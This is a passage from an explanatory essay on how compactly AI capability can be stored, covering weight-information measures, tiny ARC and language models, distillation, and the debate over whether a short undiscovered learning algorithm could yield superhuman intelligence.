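Learning from scratch also works badly when there is little data. Tacconelli reports that NNCP, which trains a transformer as it compresses, compressed a 152-kilobyte file of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* to about 3.96 bits per byte, worse than gzip. Nacrith, which comes with trained weights, compressed it to 0.918. The comparison probably overstates Nacrith's advantage, since copies of *Alice* are common on the web and its language model may have been trained on one.

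The receiver also has to repeat the whole training run. Downing reports that tufazip takes about a week on two Nvidia B200 graphics processors, with a model more than a thousand times smaller than the one in the example. The two computers must also do their arithmetic identically, because a tiny difference in rounding could make their predictions diverge and corrupt the rest of the file. Prequential coding is therefore more useful for measuring how much a model has learned than for delivering the model.

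### How many bits each weight stores

A 105.39-megabyte file determines all 163 million of tufazip's weights, so they contain at most about 5.2 bits of information each on average. The true figure must be lower, because the file also determines the text, including its arbitrary details.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) measured storage directly in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*. They trained models on invented biographies and counted how many bits of information about the people the models could recall. The models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared a thousand times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared a hundred times. Cutting the precision of the weights from 16 bits to 8 hardly changed the result.

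In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues instead trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns and so have to be memorised. They found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per weight.

At these rates, a model with 200 billion weights could hold 50 to 90 gigabytes, although its file takes up 400. A given model may use less than this capacity. Neither experiment measures skills, such as following an argument or writing a program, and nobody knows how many bits those take. But the results suggest that most of a 16-bit file of weights is not needed for storing facts.

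### Epiplexity

Counting bits does not separate useful structure from noise. A record of coin tosses can barely be compressed, but there is nothing to learn from it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi et al., 2026) proposes a measure called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", which is the amount of structural information that an observer with limited computation can extract from data.

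The definition resembles Greene's count with the weights included, but adds a time limit. Among all programs P that can predict the data X within T steps, choose the one that minimises

length(P) + expected value of −log₂ P(X).

The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity. The remaining term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to this observer. For coin tosses, the best program gives each side a probability of one half, so the epiplexity is almost zero and the entropy is as high as it can be. For a page that repeats one word, both are small. An encyclopedia has a lot of both, since it contains many regularities and many arbitrary choices.

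One way to estimate epiplexity is to measure the area between the training curve and the final loss. In the example above, that area is the 125 gigabytes the model used for learning.

This measure differs from Kolmogorov complexity because it has a time limit. A cryptographic generator can turn a short key into a long string of digits. The string has low Kolmogorov complexity, because the key and the generator's code can produce it. But an observer who doesn't have the key, and can't search for it within the time limit, can't in practice distinguish the string from random digits.

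*Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, lists three puzzles that led Finzi and colleagues to it:

- In classical theory, running a fixed calculation adds no information, but models learn useful skills from synthetic data and from playing against themselves.
- The order of the data makes no difference to its total information, but it makes a large difference to what a model learns.
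- Training only asks a model to match the distribution of its data, but the model can acquire reusable procedures and new abilities.

Chess illustrates the first puzzle. Tables of perfect endgame play and recorded games between chess programs add very little information to the rules, but a player with a few seconds per move can learn a great deal from them. A chess network's weights can therefore contain far more useful structure than the rules do.

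The second puzzle complicates Hutter's case for compression. Finzi and colleagues examine ways of arranging the same data that improve a model's performance on unfamiliar tasks but raise its training loss, which means the model compresses the data less well. Compression remains a good guide when comparing similar models on the same text, but a model may learn more that it can use elsewhere when its data is harder to predict.

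Epiplexity also depends on what information the observer already has. *Financial Epiplexity* gives the example of a program that simulates market crises. A risk model given only the simulated prices has to learn the mechanism that produces them. If it also has the simulator's source code and enough computing time to run it, there may be almost nothing left to learn.

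## How capable are the smallest models?

Researchers have investigated how small a capable model could be by building and testing small models, since this can't be determined by measuring how much information a large model's weights contain. The test results are easy to misread because quoted sizes often leave out tables of stored numbers, training data or larger models that the small model depends on.

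Several of the smallest systems solve puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. In one puzzle, the rule is to shrink the large object and give it the colour of the scattered dots. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. It gets two attempts, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder puzzles of the same form.

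### A network that learns from one puzzle

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes CompressARC, a network of 76,000 weights that learns only from the puzzle it is trying to solve. Liao and Gu looked for the shortest program that prints the whole puzzle, including the missing grid. The program can fill the missing grid with anything, but an answer that follows the same rule as the other grids should take the fewest extra bits.

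Searching through all programs would take far too long, so Liao and Gu fixed most of the program in advance:

1. The program generates a block of random numbers from a seed.
2. A neural network turns those numbers into a probability for each colour in each cell.
3. The program picks colours at random with these probabilities, using a second seed that makes the known grids come out exactly right.

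The better the network predicts the known grids, the shorter the second seed can be. Finding the actual seeds would again take exponential time, so Liao and Gu instead calculate the expected length of each seed and use gradient descent to reduce the total. After 2,000 steps, they take the network's output for the missing grid as the answer.

In one puzzle, lines divide the grid into boxes, and each box's colour depends on its direction from the centre. After 50 steps the network had copied the lines, and by step 350 it had coloured the outer boxes correctly. Liao and Gu then examined the numbers going into the network. Nearly all the remaining information was in the positions of the lines and a table matching four colours to four directions, which is roughly how a person would describe the rule.

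CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on that year's ARC contest, says that CompressARC takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single consumer graphics card. ARC Prize, the contest's organiser, puts CompressARC's score on ARC-AGI-2 at about 4%.

The program doesn't need to store its 76,000 weights, because they start out random and it learns them afresh for each puzzle. Only the source code counts, so this is a learning-program length. But the code contains considerable knowledge about ARC. By default the network treats rotations, reflections and swapped colours as equivalent, and it has special operations such as shifting a pattern by one cell. Liao and Gu call the design heavily engineered, and they used the training puzzles to guide it. An ordinary image network that also learned from each puzzle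 alone solved only 0.75%, so much of CompressARC's success probably comes from the knowledge its designers built in.

### Seven million weights and a much larger table

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has about 7 million weights. Its network has only two layers, but the program applies it repeatedly. The program keeps a current answer and a separate set of working numbers. In each cycle, it updates the working numbers six times and then uses them to revise the answer. Three cycles make up one improvement step, and the program runs up to 16 steps, the equivalent of 672 layers.

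TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek R1, a language model with 671 billion weights, scored 15.8% and 1.3%. On Sudoku, doubling the number of layers in TRM lowered its accuracy from 87.4% to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that the larger network overfitted because it had only 1,000 puzzles to learn from.

The figure of 7 million leaves out most of the numbers TRM learns. Training on ARC uses about 1,000 rotated, reflected, shifted or recoloured versions of each puzzle, and each version has its own list of 512 learned numbers, stored as a row in a table. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) counts 448 million numbers in this table for ARC-AGI-1. At 16 bits per number, the network takes 14 megabytes alone and 910 with the table. Researchers often ignore the table because the program reads only one row at a time.

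TRM cannot work without the table, though. The network is not given a puzzle's example pairs when it answers, according to *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026). It trains on those pairs beforehand, including the ones from the test puzzles, and only the puzzle's entry in the table links them to the new grid. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) gave a trained TRM the wrong entries, and its accuracy fell from 40% to zero. They suggest that each entry may act as a small program for one puzzle, with the network as its interpreter, but they have not tested this directly.

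They also found that TRM's 40% score depends on a vote among its answers to 1,000 versions of each puzzle. With a single version, it scored 29.25%. Repeating the network helped little, since the first recursion step gave 38.25% and the later ones added only about two points.

Repetition matters much more on Sudoku. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) presents a version of TRM with one set of numbers instead of two. With the same weights, it solved 85.1% of hard Sudokus after 8 improvement steps, 91.2% after 16 and 96.7% after 64. Extra running time can therefore partly substitute for extra program length, at least on this task. The simpler design also scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2.

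Zhao and colleagues shrank the table to about a fifteenth of its size and got slightly better results. They built each entry from shared parts, one for the puzzle, one for the rotation or reflection and one for the recolouring, and added a short correction for each version of a puzzle. In a single run without the corrections, a system with 15 million weights in total (30 megabytes) still solved 79.25% of ARC-AGI-1.

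| System | Weights in the network | All learned weights (ARC-AGI-1) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 76,000, relearned for each puzzle | 20% | 4% |
| TRM | 7 million | 455 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| CHARM | 14 million | 44 million | 84.0% | 46.7% |

CHARM, the full system that Zhao and colleagues built, made its largest gain on ARC-AGI-2 from extra data. Programs that generate new examples of each training puzzle's rule raised its score from 18.6% to 37.2%, and a longer training run then raised it to 46.7%. People had written such generators for ARC-AGI-1, but for ARC-AGI-2 a coding agent running GPT-5.4 wrote them and the researchers checked the results. A very large model therefore supplied part of what CHARM learned, but the table does not include that model's size.

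Language models have since moved far ahead on these puzzles, and the leading ones now solve most of ARC-AGI-2. They can also write software and answer questions about history, while CHARM can only fill in grids.

CHARM's ability carries over to some new puzzles. Zhao and colleagues froze a network trained on ARC-AGI-1 and let it learn 512 numbers, about a kilobyte, for each unfamiliar puzzle. The network solved 39.7% of 233 training puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 but only 10.8% of 114 evaluation puzzles.

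### Sixteen megabytes of English

The puzzle solvers cannot use language. In March 2026 OpenAI opened Parameter Golf, a contest to train a language model whose training code and compressed weights together fit in 16 megabytes. The size limit did not include the training text or standard software libraries. Entrants could train for up to ten minutes on eight Nvidia H100 processors. More than 1,000 people took part, according to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*.

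OpenAI's example model scored 1.2244 bits per byte on unseen web pages. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026), an analysis of the entries, gives 1.058 as the best verified score before the deadline. OpenAI later accepted an entry at 1.057.

Some of the improvement came from better measurement. The original test cut text into separate blocks, so the model had little context for the start of each block. Giving it more context lowered the score by 0.032 without changing the model. Other gains came from using the space better. Storing weights at 6 bits instead of 8 freed about 4 megabytes for more and wider layers. At that precision, 16 megabytes can hold about 21 million weights. The best entries also ran three of their eleven layers three times each, trading time for length as TRM does.

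The winning models also kept learning during the test. After predicting each passage, they adjusted their weights to it before predicting the next. The rules allowed this, but the final scores partly reflect what the models learned from the test documents.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar found that the most helpful technique among strong entries was to combine the network's predictions with simple counts of which tokens tend to follow which. They estimated its effect at 0.080 bits per byte, which is hard to believe because the verified record fell by only about 0.007 in the eight days when the technique became prominent. *Parameter Golf: Six Weeks to Build the Best LLM* (2026), a blog post, explains how some entries of this kind went wrong. One method used the token it was supposed to predict, and another used probabilities that added up to more than 1. Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded scores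 below 0.9 as suspect, but the post puts the invalid claims between 0.8 and 1.0, so some probably remained in their sample.

The post also gives samples of the models' writing. Given part of a story about a dead person's cancelled car insurance, OpenAI's example model soon produced invented words and a long run of the letter y. A near-record model continued the story sensibly, writing about the estate's creditors, who needed to "work out a payment". But when asked for 15 times 13, the same model wrote a broken phrase and then repeated the number 1000. Its chocolate cake recipe was to mix flour with milk and pour the mixture over the cake.

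A 16-megabyte model can therefore write plausible sentences, but this one could not do simple arithmetic or give usable instructions. These failures may be due as much to the ten-minute limit as to the model's size. The contest does not show how good a 16-megabyte model would be after months of training, or after being trained to answer questions.

### One to ten billion weights

Broad ability appears in models about a thousand times larger than this. A model with 7.6 billion weights takes up about 15 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, or 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, and can run on a good laptop. By early 2025, models of this size could beat some much larger ones at mathematics. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the following comparison in its report *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). MATH-500 and AIME 2024 test competition mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

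| Model | Size at 16 bits | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | undisclosed | 74.6% | 9.3% | 49.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | about 3.5 GB | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | about 15 GB | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |

Both small models clearly outperformed GPT-4o, a leading model of the previous year, in mathematics. On the science questions, which require more factual knowledge, the larger model only matched GPT-4o and the smaller one scored well below it.

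*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) tries to describe this kind of progress with a single rate. It defines a model's density as its effective size divided by its actual size, where the effective size is the number of weights a reference model would need for the same performance. If a 4-billion-weight model performs as well as a 12-billion-weight reference model, its density is 3. The law is that the highest density among available models grows exponentially:

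ln ρ_max = A·t + B,

where t is the release date and A and B are constants fitted to the data. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), the researchers, from Tsinghua University, fitted it to 29 open models and found that density doubled about every 3.3 months. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a slightly slower rate of 3.5 months for reasoning benchmarks.

A doubling every 3.3 months is a twelvefold improvement each year. If it continued, a model of 32 gigabytes would match the performance of a 400-gigabyte model after one year, one of 2.6 gigabytes after two, and one of 17 megabytes after four. The last figure is about the Parameter Golf limit, and it is hard to see how a file that small could hold the knowledge in a large model. The law describes a trend in benchmark scores and does not explain why the trend would continue. *Densing Law of LLMs* expects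 it to hold for a considerable period, but acknowledges that nobody can yet measure a model's absolute level of ability.

Part of the improvement comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DeepSeek made the two small models in the table by training models from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. In DeepSeek's tests, a 32-billion-weight model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 when it learned from R1's answers, compared with 47.0% when it learned by trial and error on its own.

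That is a large difference, but it comes from one pair of training runs, and the densing law does not separate the effect of distillation from the effects of better data, algorithms and network design. Distillation does not make the resulting file longer, so the small model's size is still an upper bound on the finished-system length, but someone had to build the large model first.

### Reasoning in 26 bytes

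Far smaller files can make a difference to someone who already has a model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, improved a 7.6-billion-weight Qwen model's mathematics by training just 13 numbers. Their method, TinyLoRA, leaves the model's stored weights alone and adds a correction to each matrix W of weights:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

Here U, Σ and V come from a standard decomposition of W and capture its strongest patterns. The matrices P₁ to P_u are random but fixed, so anyone with the same seed can regenerate them. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to v_u, and every layer can share them. Thirteen such numbers, stored at 16 bits each, take 26 bytes.

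| Numbers trained | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| all 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

On average, training the 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the improvement from training every weight. The gain on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, is uncertain because the paper's text gives the untrained model's score as 76%, which would make the gain 15 points instead of less than four.

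The method needs reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times and a program marks each answer right or wrong. Each mark carries at most one bit of information. When Morris and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate worked solutions, it reached only 83% on GSM8K with 13 numbers. They suggest that imitation also makes the model learn details of wording that are irrelevant to solving the problem, and that 13 numbers are too few to store them.

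Twenty-six bytes are also too few to store the answers to 7,500 training problems. There are only 2^208 possible updates of that length, so by a standard statistical bound, with 95% probability, the model's accuracy on new problems of the same kind is at most about 10 percentage points below its accuracy on the training problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to derive guarantees of this sort.

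The 26 bytes are also too few to hold the rules of algebra. The base model must already have been able to solve many of these problems, and the update makes it do so more reliably. Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get close to their best performance, which fits this explanation. They also note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems before. In later tests, *How Low Can You Go* (2026) found that TinyLoRA worked well on some Qwen models but changed the accuracy of other models very little. The 26 bytes are the length of an addition to particular models, and are almost no evidence of how long a program for mathematical reasoning has to be.

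### A small core that looks facts up

If a model needs little space for reasoning and much more for facts, a developer could keep the reasoning in the model and store the facts outside it. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, proposed this in 2025. His "cognitive core" would be a model of a few billion weights, built for ability at the expense of encyclopedic knowledge, that looks up the facts it lacks. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that October, he suggested that a billion weights might eventually be enough. A model of that size would take up 2 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, or 500 megabytes at 4 bits.

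*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* provides some of the best evidence that reasoning ability and factual knowledge can be separated. It tested the factual knowledge of 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Models with ten times as many weights scored about 15 percentage points higher. If the densing law applied to facts, scores for models of a given size should have risen by about 15 points a year. They rose by about 1.6 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Over roughly the same period, models of a given size became much better at reasoning benchmarks.

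We would expect this if each weight can store only a few bits, as the memorisation experiments found. Better training cannot fit many more facts into the same weights, but it can evidently teach better methods of reasoning. Because the number of facts a model knows depends so closely on its size, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also uses factual knowledge to estimate the undisclosed sizes of some models.

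These results show that reasoning can improve without more factual knowledge, but not that it would survive if a developer removed most of the facts from a model. Reasoning benchmarks consist largely of mathematics and code problems, which usually contain most of the facts needed to solve them. A doctor's work requires more outside knowledge. A model could look up whether two drugs interact, but it would first need enough medical knowledge to identify the possible interaction. It would also need a large vocabulary and a great deal of everyday knowledge to understand the page it finds. Nobody knows how many bits this minimum knowledge takes.

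For anyone without access to the library, its length counts too, and it could easily be larger than the core.

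## Is there an undiscovered simple algorithm behind general intelligence?

The code that trains a language model is already short, but it needs trillions of words of text and enormous amounts of computation. Some researchers believe that a different learning program, perhaps no longer than this one, could reach human ability with a small fraction of that text and computation. Others doubt that such a program exists, or think that the transformer is already the short algorithm and only needs to be scaled up.

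### The cortex as an existence proof

Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) makes the fullest recent argument that an undiscovered algorithm underlies general intelligence. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, believes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core", that language models lack it, and that somebody will eventually find it.

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, and he regards it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The same design learns to see, speak, move and reason. People have also used it to invent farming, science and rockets, which evolution did not prepare them for. Even if the cortex is less uniform than he thinks, he adds, the design of the whole brain still has to fit in the genome.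 Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do, and the simulations that support some of them are toy models. Byrnes infers that at least one important learning algorithm is still unknown.

Some of his readers object that the cortex may work much like a transformer. Neurons cannot run the standard training method for neural networks in its usual form, so the cortex could be using a familiar algorithm without neuroscientists recognising it. Several newer network designs, such as Mamba and RWKV, match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that all of them are close to a common limit. But that limit could apply only to this general approach, not to every possible learner.

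The small amount of language that people need is probably better evidence for Byrnes. Someone who heard or read 50,000 words a day would take in about 550 million in thirty years, while a large language model trains on ten trillion tokens or more. The comparison is rough, because people also learn from sight and touch and inherit some knowledge from evolution. Still, the gap is more than ten thousandfold, which is large enough that a better method could well exist.

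### One gaming processor

A short program may still take a lot of compute to train. AIXItl is short but could never finish a useful computation, and the size of the genome limits how long the brain's design can be, but not how much computation the brain needs.

Byrnes guesses that a program as capable and fast as a human could run on about one consumer gaming graphics processor, and could also be trained from scratch on one. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the compute that the language models of 2022 needed, using GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations as his benchmark.

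*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a forum post by an engineer who has worked on both neuroscience and graphics processors, gives a much higher estimate. It estimates that graphics processors would need 10^24 to 10^26 operations for training equivalent to the brain's, based on about 10^14 synaptic signals a second over 32 years. The table converts these figures into time on a single processor running continuously at 10^15 operations a second.

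| Estimate | Training compute (operations) | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess | 2 × 10^22 | 8 months |
| *Contra Yudkowsky*, low | 10^24 | 32 years |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 630 years |
| *Contra Yudkowsky*, high | 10^26 | 3,200 years |

With ten such processors, training would take about three weeks by Byrnes's estimate. He does not defend this guess in the essay and says it rests on his opinions about which computations the brain performs, so it is much less secure than the argument from the cortex. Even the low estimate in *Contra Yudkowsky* is 50 times higher, but a company with a few thousand processors could finish that training within a week.

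### From unimpressive to superhuman

Byrnes also thinks that once the new kind of program does anything that looks like a step towards general intelligence, it will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to make it superhuman in essentially every field. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on language models, puts the same stage at millions of person-years.

The difference comes from how the two kinds of program learn. Language models imitate human text, so they become useful quickly, but in Byrnes's view they then struggle to go beyond what people know. A brain-like program would have to work most things out for itself, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they created a new sign language with its own grammar without having one to copy. Byrnes reasons that anything that could stop such a program from becoming superhuman would also stop it from becoming useful. Once it was useful,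 its developers could add neurons, speed it up and copy it. If progress were slow, something would have to hold it back through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he cannot think what that would be.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replies in a comment under Byrnes's essay that the obstacle could be inefficiency. The first working version might need a thousand times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts. In that case, a company with a large cluster would run it, probably combined with a language model or with imitation of human work, more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman program on a gaming processor. He also notes that chess and Go programs took many years to go from weak play to champion level, and estimates that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more compute to get from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play.

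Greenblatt's account better fits how software usually develops, because first versions are seldom efficient. If he is right, people would probably have warning before the eventual program arrived, but it could be just as short.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and AlphaGo Zero

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued about the same question in 2008. They were debating "foom", the idea that a single AI system could improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Yudkowsky emphasised architecture, the basic design of a mind. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, but a few changes in design seem to have made an enormous difference. Hanson replied that those changes were a one-time gain that let people accumulate culture. He expected AI to depend on accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts from many companies.

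Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had taken a similar view in *The Society of Mind* (1986), where he explained intelligence as the work of many simple mechanisms with no single principle behind them. Humans did not evolve separate mechanisms for chemistry or for writing software, so on this view each mechanism has to serve many tasks. A program built this way could be general but long, since each mechanism adds to its length.

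In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing against itself and reached a superhuman level in three days. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side of the debate. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had learned from human games and used two networks, one to suggest moves and one to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used one network and no human games, and it played better. Centuries of human knowledge about Go had proved unnecessary, and one laboratory had succeeded without a market of specialised suppliers. In about two years, Go programs had also gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far beyond human ability, without any program improving its own design.

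Hanson replied that computer science had long had simple, general tools with superhuman abilities, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. Most useful software combines such tools in complicated ways, and managing that complexity is usually the main difficulty. He could believe that researchers would find more tools, but not that the last one would let a small team outdo everyone else. He thought the best evidence would be the complexity of systems that are already broadly capable, and suggested the human brain as an example.

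Yudkowsky acknowledged that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. This is a serious limitation, because a few lines of code can predict exactly what happens after any move in Go, but no such code exists for a hospital or a company. *Contra Yudkowsky* adds that AlphaZero, the program's successor, trained on 5,000 specialised chips and needed far more games to surpass people than any human expert plays in a lifetime, so the brain still learned more from each game.

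Language models made it possible to compare the two views on a much wider range of tasks. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, later commented under Yudkowsky's post that many of its points also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, since one simple transformer had beaten all sorts of specialised programs. But language models get most of their ability from text that people accumulated over centuries, which partly supports Hanson. Yudkowsky's view therefore describes the learning-program length better, and Hanson's describes the finished-system length better.

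### If it exists, why has nobody found it?

Byrnes associates another objection with Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. If a much more powerful approach existed, somebody would already have found it, because the rewards would be so great. Companies have spent billions of dollars on AI, and thousands of researchers have looked for improvements.

*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* supports this objection with the history of video games. Each new generation of consoles gave programmers more to work with, and within a few years they had found nearly everything the hardware could do, but nobody will ever run a modern game engine on a 1970s Atari. The post applies the same reasoning to minds. Evolution spent hundreds of millions of years designing brains and arrived at similar solutions in separate lineages, and AI researchers have since rediscovered neural networks.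 A method many times more efficient would have to be very different from what both searches found, and each year without a breakthrough makes it less likely that such a method exists.

Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in fields with so much money at stake. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, all of which people could have invented years earlier. He also mentions the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who found a simple way to reason about cause and effect after decades of confusion among scientists. But suitcases are easy to improve and few people were trying, whereas a better learning algorithm would have been worth billions to any of the companies looking for one. Byrnes's strongest argument is still the brain, since evolution produced a learner that needs far less text than current AI models do. If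 *Contra Yudkowsky* is right that this learner is itself a neural network, the missing idea may be smaller than Byrnes supposes.

### Is the transformer already the short algorithm?

A transformer trained by gradient descent might already be the simple core. The programmer Malte Skarupke observes in *How LLMs Keep on Getting Better* (2026) that the source code of a current open model still looks much like the 2017 transformer design, a stack of three kinds of component. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain much of what makes language models work. At three kilobytes a page, that is 90 kilobytes.

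Greenblatt argues that, even so, it took many years of research to get this far. Skarupke likewise describes progress as many improvements, large and small, in a hundred different directions. On this account, most of the work comes after finding a simple core, in getting the details right.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks the details have contributed less than people suppose. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and the right settings for it, have made training less than ten times more efficient. His estimate excludes changes that are hard to measure this way, such as methods for handling longer texts and training models to reason.

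His estimate draws on MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which tested many innovations one at a time. Most gave small gains that did not depend on the size of the training run, and together they came to less than a factor of ten. Most of the total improvement came from a few innovations that help more as training runs grow, above all the transformer. Suppose a transformer is 10 times as efficient as its predecessor in a small training run and 100 times as efficient in a large one. Developers who move from small runs to large ones will seem to have made their algorithms ten times better, even if the algorithms have not changed.

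Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small training program by Andrej Karpathy. It matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, whereas training GPT-2 cost about $43,000. Byrnes suggests the following breakdown of that 600-fold saving:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Better training data | 8 |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithm | 5 |
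| Code that uses the hardware more fully | 2.5 |

The factors are guesses he chose to fit the total, and he says he is far from an expert on training language models. If the guesses are roughly right, seven years of work on the learning algorithm itself accounted for a factor of only five.

Byrnes concludes that researchers usually get close to the limit of an approach soon after they discover it, and he expects the same of his brain-like program. But this history also supports the view he opposes, because a short program has already produced broad ability, and most of the later gains came from data, hardware and scale. The history gives no sign of a second short program that would do the same with a thousandth of the compute, although it doesn't rule one out.

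### Two old problems solved in November 2026

Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, to show that a problem can stay unsolved despite large rewards. The hypothesis carried a million-dollar prize. He did not know why nobody had proved it, but he warned against assuming that the proof must be extremely complicated, since many proofs are elegant once found.

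On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof around 2035.

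The proof was about 17 million lines long. Torres reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Five days after the release, Claude, Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic published a version of about 76,000 lines. It also passed every check described in Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Jay estimates in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (2026) that the new version corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages.

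The first working proof was more than 200 times as long as it needed to be. Volunteers who tried to shorten it by deleting unused code could remove only about 8%, and their version never compiled. The large reduction required a complete rewrite. Neural networks may be similar, in which case deleting weights from a large model could still leave a program much longer than the shortest one with the same abilities.

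The 76,000 lines also don't include Mathlib, Lean's library of existing mathematics, which they rely on. Jay says the original proof was seven times the size of Mathlib, which would make Mathlib about 2.5 million lines. Only 6.6% of the original proof was the final argument. The rest built the tools for it, including mature theories that Mathlib lacked. One number theorist told *Quanta Magazine* that the proof drew on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

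So Byrnes was right that money and fame do not guarantee a quick solution. But much of what the proof needed did not exist until recently, so it was not a simple idea that everyone had overlooked for 167 years. This fits Christiano's view that people tend to find valuable things soon after they become possible.

The proof also bears on Byrnes's prediction that language models would remain ordinary research aids, comparable to programming tools or search engines. Alpöge guided Claude for months, but no search engine has contributed as much to a proof. Byrnes's larger claim, that language models will never become superintelligent, is still open. His example of what they could not do was to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help, which a proof does not test.

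The other problem was to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, known as a minimum spanning tree. *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026) cites papers going back to 1926. A simple method is to take the links in order of increasing weight and skip any that joins points already connected. Computer scientists wanted a method that uses no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of links, and Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) supplied one in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*.

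Capable people can evidently miss an algorithm for decades, but the practical gain here was tiny. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle had already come within a factor that grows so slowly that it never exceeds about 4 for any network that could fit in the universe. Byrnes needs an undiscovered algorithm a thousand times better than the known ones, and this example doesn't support that.

In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method for the same problem that uses blind search to find the best procedure for very small networks and then applies it to large ones. They proved that no method based on comparing costs could be faster by more than a constant factor, but they could not determine how fast theirs was. If the new algorithm also works by comparing costs, their method had the desired speed all along. An existing learning algorithm could likewise be close to the best possible one,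 and researchers could use it for years without knowing that.

### Can AI models invent a better training method?

If a better learning algorithm exists, language models may find it. Byrnes doubts they will, but adds that it would make little difference to his argument, which is about what happens after the discovery. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the Riemann proof should work on any problem with a definite test, including improving AI.

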